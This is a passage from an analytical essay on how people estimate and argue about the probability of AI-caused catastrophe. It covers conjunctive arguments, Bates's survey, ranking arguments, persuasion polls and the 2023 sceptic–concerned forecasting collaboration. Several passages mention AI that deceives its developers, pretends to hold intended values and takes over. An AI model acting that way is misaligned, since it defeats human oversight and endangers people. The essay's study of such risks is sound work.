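People also make the opposite mistake. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was. The second group gave higher probabilities, though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) warns that each extra detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing.

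A vivid account of an AI takeover may contain a dozen such details. Writing them out as steps helps you notice how much has to happen for the story to come true. Carlsmith points out that squeezing an argument into a few premises can hide this. Some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be hit by lightning on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you. Soares agrees that some arguments are like this, but thinks the case for AI catastrophe isn't.

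Writing a multi-step argument for the opposite conclusion, as Soares suggests, is a better check than changing the number of steps. For example, humanity might survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. (These numbers are illustrative, not Soares's own estimates.) *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a similar concern that asking how humanity avoids a catastrophe, rather than how it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, leads people to underestimate the risk.

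Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of Soares's three conditions failed, just as a catastrophe might happen even if some of his own six premises were false. Someone who accepted both products, 5.1% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, would still have about 72% left for futures that neither argument describes.

### Catastrophe by other routes

Let A mean that all the premises of an argument are true, and let C be a catastrophe. Then

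**P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)**

If the argument is valid, P(C | A) is 1 and the first term is the product of the premises' probabilities. The last term is the chance of catastrophe by other routes. Anyone who reports only the product treats that chance as zero.

Carlsmith describes the 5% as a lower bound for this reason. For example, developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which implies that P(C | not A) is between 1% and 2%. This still leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AIs seeking power, such as those caused by people misusing AI.

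The table shows three people who all think an argument has a 5% chance of being sound.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument isn't sound | Total probability now | Probability after someone refutes a premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 2% |
| 20% | 24% | 20% |

Refuting the argument should cut the first person's estimate by a factor of about 50. It should hardly change the estimate of the third, which never rested mainly on that argument. Refuting an argument doesn't refute its conclusion, and the probability that remains depends on the reader's prior and on any other arguments they accept.

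It also depends on which premise fails. On Carlsmith's figures, in 37% of the cases where the argument fails, nobody can build APS systems by 2070, and a takeover by then would be very unlikely. If only the second premise fails, somebody might still build an APS system. Carlsmith would feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that any of the six premises was false. Someone who worries because they sense that powerful technology is dangerous in general would have less reason to relax.

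A prior can also enter after the multiplication. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, starts from a list of 11 claims, at least one of which must be true if there is to be no catastrophe. Robins gives most of them a probability and gets a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. Three general considerations then bring this down:

- Past predictions of humanity's doom have failed (a factor of 0.75).
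- Superforecasters give a very low probability (0.2).
- AI developers and governments don't behave as though they expect a catastrophe (0.6).

Together these come to 0.09, and 0.09 × 30.63% is 2.76%. But Robins treats the factors as likelihood ratios, so they should multiply the odds instead of the probability, which gives a probability of 3.8%.

One commenter observed that the three factors largely determine the answer, because they limit it to 9% whatever the 11 claims imply. The arithmetic mistake causes that limit. If the claims had implied 99%, the correct calculation would have given 90%. The factors still lower the odds by 3.5 bits, but the largest rests on weak evidence. It comes from the 0.12% in the 2023 discussion, and another commenter noted that the organisers of that discussion had looked for people sceptical about AI risk.

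### Lists of dangers and lists of safeguards

Some people argue for AI risk with a list instead of a chain. A commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* thought there were dozens of independent ways for AI to cause a mass extinction, each with a chance of around 10%, so that at least one was more than 99% likely to happen. The arithmetic works if there are 44 of them:

**1 − 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.99**

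Zoellner answered that there are also dozens of ways for AI to prevent a mass extinction.

The commenter's argument is weak because it assumes the disasters are independent. Suppose that all 44 disasters require an AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, that such an AI has a 15% chance of existing, and that each disaster is two-thirds likely if it does. Each disaster still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one happens can't be more than 15%. In general, the probability of at least one item on a list is no lower than the probability of the most likely item and no higher than the sum of all the items' probabilities. For 44 disasters at 10% each, it could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

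Lists can also exploit people's preference for middling probabilities, but they push the final estimate up, while chains push it down. Someone reluctant to give any danger a probability below 1% will put the chance that at least one of 100 independent dangers occurs at 63% or more, and listing more dangers will raise that estimate further.

Zoellner's reply has its own problem. A list of safeguards doesn't cancel an equally long list of dangers, because humanity has to avoid every danger. Another participant compared the two lists to medicine, where there are a thousand ways to die and a thousand cures, yet everyone eventually dies. The length of either list matters less than whether its items work separately or all at once. If there are 44 independent dangers at 10% each and 44 safeguards that each halve one of them, the chance of disaster falls only from 99% to 90%. A single safeguard with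 a 50% chance of stopping all 44 would reduce it to about 50%.

Zoellner also said that a fair count should include the extinctions AGI would prevent, for instance by stopping a pandemic. That is right if the question is whether the world would be safer with AGI, but it isn't a reason to lower the probability that AGI itself causes a catastrophe. People who trade lists of arguments often argue about both questions at once.

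A long list of arguments can also mislead when an advocate has selected them. Suppose there are 100 minor considerations on each side, and each would change the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 1.2. An advocate presents 20 that favour catastrophe. A reader who multiplies all 20 factors would raise the odds by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. But the advocate could have found 20 such points whether or not the danger was real, so a reader who knows how the advocate chose them should barely change the odds.

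Zoellner ignores long lists completely, arguing that anyone could write an equally long list of reasons for optimism. That is too drastic, since one item on a list of 100 might be a strong argument by itself. It would be better to judge the two or three best arguments on each side and ignore how many others there are. Selection can still bias this comparison if worried people have spent far more time looking for arguments than unworried people have. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk were mostly already concerned about it, and he expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

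### Uncertainty about every step

In 2022 Alex Bates argued that people who multiply the probabilities of an argument's premises overestimate AI risk because they ignore their uncertainty about each probability. Bates asked 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk for their probabilities at each step of a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. This version assumed that AGI would be built, set no deadline, and covered only AI that escapes human control.

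Bates then created 5,000 imaginary respondents by picking a real respondent's answer at random for each step, and multiplied each set of answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or more. Bates got the headline figure of 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The products are often low because one very small answer makes the whole product small, and the other answers can't raise it because none can exceed 100%.

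Critics replied that someone who has to make a decision needs the ordinary, arithmetic mean. Suppose two theories are equally likely to be true. On one the risk is 1%, and on the other it is 49%. The formula for total probability gives

**0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 49% = 25%**

The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 20%, a person who uses 9% will turn it down. But over many such cases, a quarter would end in catastrophe, so the precaution is worth taking.

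If the steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, however widely opinions on each step vary. So uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself justify lowering the final probability. Bates answered that any average leaves out the spread, and that governments and funders should try to find out whether the risk is really low or really high. That is a good reason for more research, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right number to compare with a policy's threshold.

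Another objection is that Bates's method combines different people's answers. Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If you choose between their answers at random for each step, the average is 2.6%, because 63 of the 64 possible combinations include at least one of the first respondent's low figures. They probably disagree for some general reason that affects every step, and mixing their answers ignores it.

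Bates's survey allows a direct comparison, since Bates also calculated the results with each person's answers kept together.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Bates found only limited correlation between the answers to different steps and didn't think it undermined the method, but keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. For a policy decision, 17.3% is the best of these four summaries of what the respondents believed, though it is only the average opinion of 42 people who read forums about AI risk and chose to fill in a questionnaire.

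## Ranking arguments when the conclusion is disputed

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is might still agree about which arguments for it are better. Zoellner's post, *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, sorts them into grades:

- **Bad** arguments are long lists of claims, most of which have no evidence behind them. The main example is *A List of Lethalities*, in which Yudkowsky gives dozens of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.
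- **Weak** arguments say that AGI will be powerful and that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, so AGI could doom us all.
- **Strong** arguments take only a sentence or two to state, and each of their claims is self-evident or has evidence to support it.

During the discussion, Zoellner added a grade for arguments that assume one particular path to AGI and show that it ends badly. Zoellner thought these arguments were at least logical but counted for little if the path was unlikely. Zoellner knew of no strong argument for doom and invited readers to supply one.

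Zoellner's example of a strong argument is about nuclear power. Experts say it costs more than solar power. Zoellner thinks they are wrong, because regulations require nuclear plants to be as safe as possible, so nuclear power can never be cheaper than sources without such a rule. Zoellner likes this argument because opponents can look for evidence against it, for instance by checking whether nuclear power is cheaper in other countries. That is a merit, but if regulation makes nuclear power expensive, the experts are right about its cost, and the argument doesn't support Zoellner's conclusion. Zoellner didn't notice this gap, even though the argument is only two sentences long.

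### Replies to Zoellner's grades

The commenter who started from about 50% thought the arguments for survival were no better than those for doom. The commenter compared the debate to people arguing, before the internal combustion engine was invented, about whether anyone could survive driving a speedboat at 90 miles an hour. If the arguments on both sides are equally weak, they cancel out and leave everyone at their prior, whether that was 13% or 50%. It therefore doesn't follow that 50% would be a more logical estimate for Zoellner than 2–20%, as another participant concluded.

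Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also argue that optimists need to explain themselves. They describe four ways for humanity to survive and raise a problem for each:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But recent progress, and the talent and money going into AI, suggest otherwise.
- Humanity bans the research. But developers are in a race, and each has a reason to continue.
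- Powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they may compete with people for resources and resist human plans to control them.
- People detect and disable any dangerous AI. But the more powerful AIs become, the more reliable the safeguards have to be.

Cappelen and colleagues say such survival stories may be as speculative as stories of destruction. But humanity needs only one of the four to come true. If each has a 50% chance of coming true given that the earlier ones have failed, humanity has a 94% chance of surviving. So a person can doubt every survival story and still reasonably expect survival.

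Other commenters objected to the requirement that a strong argument be short. One said that an argument's length depends largely on what the speaker and listener already share. "Her fingerprints were on the gun" is a strong argument in one sentence only because everyone knows about fingerprints. Someone who had never heard of them would need a much longer explanation, but the evidence would be just as strong. But, as another participant said, leaving premises unstated doesn't make a conclusion more likely. Zoellner was right to worry about how many things must be true for a conclusion to hold, but the number of sentences is a poor measure of that.

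Requiring premises to be self-evident has a different problem, which is that people disagree about which ones are. One commenter argued that AI won't have values friendly to humans because nobody knows how to give an AI any particular values, and most of the people building the most advanced systems don't see this as a real problem. The commenter called this self-evidently true, noted that Zoellner disagreed, and asked, "What now?" Someone else answered that a claim can't be self-evident if many people disagree with it. By that standard, hardly any premise that matters in the dispute about AGI is self-evident.

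Another reply was that most arguments for almost any claim are bad or weak, whether or not the claim is true. This limits what anyone can infer from finding many poor arguments. Suppose 95% of arguments for true claims are poor, compared with 99% of arguments for false ones. If ten randomly chosen arguments for a claim are all poor, the odds that the claim is true should fall by only about a third (0.95¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰ = 0.66).

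Failing to find a strong argument after a thorough search is better evidence against a claim. If a search would find one 80% of the time for a true claim and 5% of the time for a false one, finding none should divide the odds that the claim is true by nearly five (0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21). Zoellner's public request was a search of this kind. One commenter thought it would miss the best arguments, because those explain how to build a dangerous AI and people who know them therefore have a reason to keep quiet. Another replied that if software developers thought about security this way, they would negligently leave their products full of vulnerabilities.

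### Five criteria

A ranking is easier to defend if it grades arguments by these criteria instead of by length:

1. The conclusion follows from the premises, or at least is very likely if they are true.
2. There is good evidence for the premises that doesn't rely on the conclusion.
3. That evidence is more probable if the conclusion is true than if it is false.
4. The argument adds something to the other arguments.
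5. It survives the best objection anyone has made to it.

The third criterion is the likelihood ratio, and the other four mostly help to estimate it, so the criteria should not be added up as separate scores. The argument "AI companies employ many engineers, so AGI will cause a catastrophe" has excellent evidence for its premise, but it should rank last because the premise would be just as true if AGI were safe.

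The fourth criterion means that an argument's value depends on what a reader has already heard. Suppose two arguments each have a ratio of 3 alone, but together have a ratio of 4 instead of 9 because they rely on much of the same evidence. Whichever one the reader hears second contributes a factor of only 1.33. To handle this, a commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* suggested asking people, for each argument, what their probability of catastrophe would be if they had seen only that argument. A person's prior would affect the probabilities they gave but not how they ranked the arguments.

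A ranking also needs a fixed conclusion. Experts' 5% estimate of the chance of extinction is a good reason to think the risk isn't negligible, but a poor reason to think a catastrophe is likely. The comparison below uses the conclusion that AGI will cause an existential catastrophe.

### Four arguments compared

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Katja Grace and Nathan Young, August 2024) provides a convenient set to rank. Some concern AIs that seek harmful goals, make most decisions for us, or change the world too fast for people to keep up. Others concern people who use AI to impose their values or to invent terrible weapons. AI Impacts warns that the arguments often share scenarios or evidence.

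According to **the second species argument**, humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and coordinating, any "species" with better abilities would come to dominate humans, and AI will be such a species. The conclusion follows, but the premises are open to doubt. Humans may owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to culture, which lets them store and share what they learn. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them. Powerful countries have ruled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* likewise questions the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones to extinction.

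The most serious objection to the second species argument is that animals evolved to survive and spread, but an AI might have no such drive. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Carlsmith, who often uses the argument when there is time for only two sentences, but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

**The large impacts argument** is that AI will affect the world enormously and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The first premise is probably true but vague. Electricity also has enormous effects, yet few people think electricity companies might end humanity. An earlier version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), concludes instead that AI development is especially worth trying to influence, which someone who expects AGI to go well could accept. The same page quotes a "strong version" by the AI researcher Richard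 Ngo, in which AGI makes humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. This version is stronger, but it is the same as the second species argument.

**The expert opinion argument** is that the people best placed to judge, such as AI researchers and forecasters, often give human extinction or similar disempowerment a median probability of between 0.4% and 5%. Surveys support these figures, but AI Impacts knows of no such group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. On LessWrong, one commenter recalled that AI experts used to dismiss the idea of AGI. Another replied that the experts could have kept dismissing the risk, so it is important evidence that they now take it seriously.

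Expert opinion also overlaps with the rest of the list, because many experts formed their views by considering the other arguments. Asking AI systems doesn't provide an independent opinion either, because the models learned from human writing, which includes these same arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models the question from the researcher survey, and almost all named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

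Expert opinion can push readers in opposite directions. Suppose experts put the risk at 5% and two readers adopt that estimate. The reader who started at 1% multiplies their odds by about 5, while the reader who started at 24% divides theirs by 6. Readers will all rank the argument from expert opinion in the same place only if they agree on how likely experts would be to say 5% if a catastrophe were coming, and how likely if it weren't.

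**The learned values argument** is a case for safety. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, had set it out two years before the list of ten. In brief:

1. Developers can train AI on a great many examples of what people value.
2. AI systems that learn from many examples usually come close to what the examples show.
3. Close is good enough, because people's own values already differ from one another.

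Therefore, advanced AI will probably have values that people can live with.

Grace supports the second premise by pointing to AI systems that generate pictures of faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would ruin a face, yet an AI that has learned from photographs rarely makes that mistake. Someone writing a list of human values might forget the dislike of boredom, but developers now train AI on examples instead of writing such lists.

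The best objection, which Grace acknowledges, is that the AI might be a schemer that only pretends to have the intended values. Nobody knows how close an AI's values need to be to the intended ones, either.

| | Second species | Large impacts | Expert opinion | Learned values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Yes | Barely | Only if experts can judge this | Probably |
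| Is there good evidence for the premises? | Some, but not that AI will act like a species | Yes, but they are vague | For the figures, but not for the experts' skill | Some, but mostly from simpler tasks |
| Is the evidence more probable if the conclusion is true? | Somewhat | Hardly | Unclear | Somewhat, unless AIs pretend |
| Does it add to the other arguments? | Yes | No | Little | Yes |
| What is the best objection? | AI may not want to dominate | So does electricity | No long-range track record | AI may only pretend |

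Among the arguments for danger, the second species argument is clearly better than the large impacts argument. Expert opinion probably ranks between them, though a reader with no time to study the subject could reasonably put it first. The learned values argument is about as good as the second species argument. Both are specific and have some evidence behind them, and the largest gap in both concerns what advanced AIs will want.

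### Agreeing on the order but not the conclusion

Suppose Alice and Bob, whose priors are still 0.1% and 20%, both accept this assessment and agree on the invented likelihood ratios below. The last two columns show the probability each would assign after reading only the argument in that row.

| Argument | Likelihood ratio | Alice (from 0.1%) | Bob (from 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second species | 2 | 0.20% | 33% |
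| Expert opinion | 1.3 | 0.13% | 25% |
| Large impacts | 1.1 | 0.11% | 22% |
| Learned values (safety) | 0.6 | 0.06% | 13% |

Alice and Bob put the arguments in the same order, and so would anyone else who accepted these ratios. If o is a person's prior odds and L₁ and L₂ are the ratios of two arguments, then

**o × L₁ > o × L₂ whenever L₁ > L₂**

for any o above zero. The prior multiplies both sides by the same number, so it can't change which is larger.

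When people compare opposing arguments by percentage points, their priors can seem to change which argument is stronger. Someone who starts at 90% would rise 4.7 points after the second species argument and fall 5.6 points after the learned values argument, and might conclude that the learned values argument, which favors safety, was stronger. For Bob, the second species argument moves the estimate further, by 13 points against 7. Measured in odds, the second species argument is stronger for both, because it multiplies the odds by 2 while the learned values argument divides them by 1.67, whatever the reader's prior.

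Suppose Alice and Bob read all four arguments and, for simplicity, ignore any overlap between them. The ratios multiply to 1.7, which raises Alice's probability to 0.17% and Bob's to 30%. They still disagree about AGI almost as much as before, even though they agree on which argument is best, by how much, and how strong the four are together.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the top argument is any good. Philosophers who reject every argument for the existence of God can still say which one is best. *Against AI as an existential risk* compiles the most convincing case against AI risk that its writer could make, but the writer remarked in the comments that the best arguments for a position can still be "pretty bad". On the other side of the debate, AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* says that the evidence on balance suggests a substantial risk, although none of the arguments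 AI Impacts knows of appears conclusive.

How strong the best argument needs to be depends on what it is used to justify. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that AIs will seek power, which it calls one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI. It says that today's unprecedented international concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument". That is reasonable if the concern leads to expensive policies. But an argument that is far from convincing can still justify a cheap precaution that would be worthwhile at a 1% risk.

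### How a ranking can mislead

All ten of AI Impacts' arguments are for danger. Even a perfect ranking of them couldn't show that the danger is real, because it wouldn't compare them with arguments for safety. AI Impacts lists counterarguments under each entry, but these are objections to individual arguments for danger, not arguments for safety. A commenter on LessWrong found them consistently bad, as though the compilers hadn't talked to good critics. The commenter would have mentioned that current AI models have a sophisticated understanding of human motives, which they learned from human writing. This weakens the premise that nobody will work out how to give AI acceptable goals, though an AI can understand people's goals without sharing them.

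People can also choose neutral-sounding criteria that guarantee the result. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs the reasoning of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who is optimistic about AI. Two of its premises are that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation instead of science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Calling a catastrophe an extraordinary claim gives it a low prior, so a person who grades arguments this way is letting their view of the conclusion affect the grades. The testability rule would also exclude confident optimism, because nobody can run an experiment today that shows AGI will be safe in 2100. Researchers can test some of the premises on each side, such as whether AIs try to avoid being shut down.

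People worried about AGI risk also have restrictive criteria. When Zoellner asked for evidence, one commenter told Zoellner to read the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. Zoellner refused to read 500 pages before getting an answer. But Zoellner's own limit of two sentences would exclude most of science. You can test a criterion by applying it to something you already believe for good reasons. If it would make you reject the theory of evolution, it is too strict for arguments about AI.

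People may dispute the ratios themselves, as Alice and Bob did over the AI that behaved well in tests. This is the hardest limit to deal with, because no choice of criteria will prevent it. For example, someone who expects dangerous AIs to conceal their aims might give the learned values argument a ratio close to 1 and rank it last, while Alice ranks it near the top.

Even then, people may agree on part of the ranking. Suppose a group's estimates range from 1.5 to 4 for the second species argument, from 1 to 1.2 for large impacts, and from 1 to 2 for expert opinion. Everyone in the group ranks second species above large impacts, because the lowest estimate for second species is higher than the highest for large impacts. The estimates for expert opinion overlap with both, so the group may not agree on where to place it. It would be more honest to report only that second species ranks above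 large impacts and leave expert opinion unranked.

### What the public finds compelling

An alternative is to let an audience rank the arguments. Grace and Young tried this in 2024 and reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* They surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the risk again. The eleven arguments were the ten from the list and a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

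Every argument, including the one about music, got an average rating between 2 and 3. In the main poll 65% of people kept their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. If each person who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. For someone at the average starting estimate of 24%, that multiplies the odds by 1.07, which is a tenth of a bit. Some of the movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because a slider is hard to set to the same number twice.

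The music argument ranked third for how compelling people found it and third from last for how much it raised their estimates of the danger. Grace and Young saw this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell real arguments from noise. A commenter on the same LessWrong post was more charitable, pointing out that the survey asked how compelling the argument was, and it is a compelling argument that AI will contribute to music. People who rated it highly but didn't change their estimates may have understood it correctly. Some other answers are harder to explain, such as that of a participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

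Counterarguments made a large difference. In the first poll, which listed them under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't move. In the polls without them, estimates rose overall. People who had already heard that AI might be dangerous, but had never heard the objections, learned only the objections, so they were right to lower their estimates if the objections were any good. One reader of the results found it embarrassing that a few objections could reverse the effect of an argument, and suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. That might reverse the effect again, in which case the survey would mostly be measuring which side's points people read last.

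Expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people often cite it in public to justify concern about AI. The survey's version gave 5% as an example of what experts think, so most people who start above 5% and trust experts should lower their estimates when they read it. Voters on LessWrong also ranked expert opinion last, but commenters there gave different reasons, including that it helps only people who don't know the subject. Two audiences can therefore give an argument the same low rank without either claiming that its premises are false.

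The arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing AI, AI helping to create catastrophic technologies, and events moving too fast. The second species argument came in the next group and the large impacts argument came near the bottom, which matches the order the five criteria gave. This match only mildly supports either ranking, because 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, or about 45 for each, and only about 16 of those would have changed their estimate at all.

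Zoellner proposed testing arguments on a more demanding audience, and said that an argument would be neither bad nor weak if it changed the consensus of superforecasters, or of any group with an average P(doom) below 20%. Experienced forecasters are probably harder to fool than the general public, so persuading them would be stronger evidence that an argument is good. Failing to persuade them would be weaker evidence against it, because they might already have taken the argument into account.

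## Whether evidence and debate bring people together

Zoellner's test assumes that people with a low P(doom) would raise it if they saw good enough reasons. Similarly, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, people who keep watching the same evidence end up with nearly the same probabilities, however far apart they started. Unlike Aumann's theorem, these results don't require a common prior.

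### When shared evidence overcomes different priors

The statistician Leonard Savage described the simplest case in 1954. Two people have the same list of hypotheses and watch the same long series of independent observations, such as tosses of a coin. Both will become nearly certain of the true hypothesis as long as:

- neither of them started by giving it a probability of zero
- they agree on how probable each hypothesis makes each observation
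- no other hypothesis on the list makes every observation exactly as probable as the true one does

With only two hypotheses, H and not-H, each observation x adds log₂[P(x | H) / P(x | not-H)] bits in favour of H. If H is true, the average over many observations settles at

**D = Σ P(x | H) × log₂[P(x | H) / P(x | not-H)]**

where the sum covers every possible observation. D is zero if H and not-H give each observation the same probability, and positive otherwise. After n observations, both people have about n × D bits in favour of the truth. If D is positive, this total eventually outweighs any prior above zero.

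Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the only alternative is that it is fair. Each toss then provides 0.029 bits of evidence on average. Bob, who initially gives the true hypothesis a 20% chance, will typically need about 300 tosses to reach 99%. Alice, who starts at 0.1%, will need about 570. After 200 tosses, they will typically be far apart in percentage points, with Bob at about 93% and Alice at about 5%. After 570, their odds will still differ by 8 bits, but this hardly matters because both will be at about 99% or higher.

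In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result, which doesn't need the observations to resemble repeated tosses. Let P stand for Alice's probabilities and Q for Bob's. If Bob gives zero probability to everything that Alice does, he should be certain that, as the shared data accumulate,

**the largest value of |P(A | data) − Q(A | data)| → 0**

where A can be any future event that they could observe. In other words, he should expect her forecasts and his to merge. If she also gives zero probability to everything that he does, she should expect the same.

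Neither theorem limits how long it can take people to agree. A theory on which AGI behaves well until it takes over and a theory on which it behaves well for ever can make the same predictions up to the day of the takeover. Any survivors would then agree about what had happened, which is consistent with the theorems but too late to help anyone decide what to do beforehand.

The condition about zero probabilities is also easier to break than it looks. Few people would call an AI takeover impossible, but someone who has never thought of a particular way it could happen hasn't given that possibility any probability, and evidence can't raise the probability of something they haven't considered.

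### Whether AI's record so far can settle the dispute

Some people argue that D is practically zero for AGI risk. One theory is that AI systems will learn to deceive their developers and eventually take over. Another is that companies and governments will notice problems and correct them. Both theories predict the rapid improvement in AI, heavy investment, some misbehaviour and lack of catastrophe seen so far. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior.

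The argument depends on the lack of a well-tested theory of AGI, not on AGI being unprecedented. Astronomers could be confident that an asteroid was going to hit Earth even if none ever had, because they have tested their theory of orbits on thousands of other objects. Rival theories of AGI differ on the basic mechanism, and nobody has an equivalent set of tests for them.

Critics reply that ordinary life is full of relevant evidence. When people argue about AGI, they appeal to how algorithms learn, how companies compete and how governments respond to danger, and their opponents cite other facts about the same things. Critics think a patient enough reasoner could use these facts to work out which theory is right. Defenders of the argument answer that even a large amount of evidence is useless if it fits the competing theories equally well. They say each side can adjust its theory to fit events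 without changing its claims about catastrophe.

The critics seem right that the ratio isn't exactly 1. A ratio of 1 would require both theories to have made every development equally probable, and small differences add up. A hundred independent observations that each favour one theory by a ratio of just 1.05 would together favour it by 132, or 7 bits. A theory that predicted an event also deserves more credit than one that somebody altered afterwards to fit it. But developments in AI are far from independent, and many of them bear on how fast AI is improving, not on whether it will be dangerous. So the available evidence could easily favour one theory, but by much less than 7 bits.

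A further problem is that two people may update in opposite directions on the same news. If an AI finds thousands of security flaws in widely used software, one person may see a new weapon and another a chance to fix the flaws. Suppose the gap between them is G bits, each development changes it by d bits, and a share w of developments widen it. Each development then narrows the gap by d(1 − 2w) on average, so the expected number needed to close it is

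**G / [d(1 − 2w)]**

For a gap of 8 bits and developments worth 0.1 bits each, this gives:

| Share of developments that widen the gap | Average number needed to close it |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 80 |
| 25% | 160 |
| 40% | 400 |
| 49% | 4,000 |
| 50% or more | No finite average |

This model is probably too bleak, because it keeps w fixed, but evidence can change how people read later results. Alice, for example, found the AI's first three good test results reassuring but not the fourth.

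As a remedy, the people who make this argument suggest that rivals agree on what a test result would mean before anyone runs the test. If both sides accept in advance that a particular finding would be evidence of higher risk, neither can reinterpret it later without admitting they have changed their mind.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried something similar in its 2023 discussion between sceptical and concerned participants. It used a format psychologists call adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the results in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

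The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers, whom the organisers chose partly on recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

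| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

In odds, the gap between the medians fell from a factor of 333 to 208, or from 8.4 bits to 7.7. Even this small change owed a good deal to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave as their reason the way the public and governments were responding to AI risk. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (One more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.)

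The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, so their estimates nearly matched. But the most and least worried sceptics were about 14 bits apart, almost twice the distance between the two groups' medians.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In a final survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that these lists mostly matched what the other side would have said. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This point mirrors the sceptics' argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

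Part of the gap comes from the definition. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a thriving economy wouldn't count, though it would under this report's definition. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think a takeover was more likely to fall short of the study's threshold. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%, or 5.5 bits apart.

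### The search for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's credence on the main dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of them about events before the end of 2030, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen, because the three numbers have to fit together:

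**P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)**

Here U is an existential catastrophe by 2100 and C is the event in the crux.

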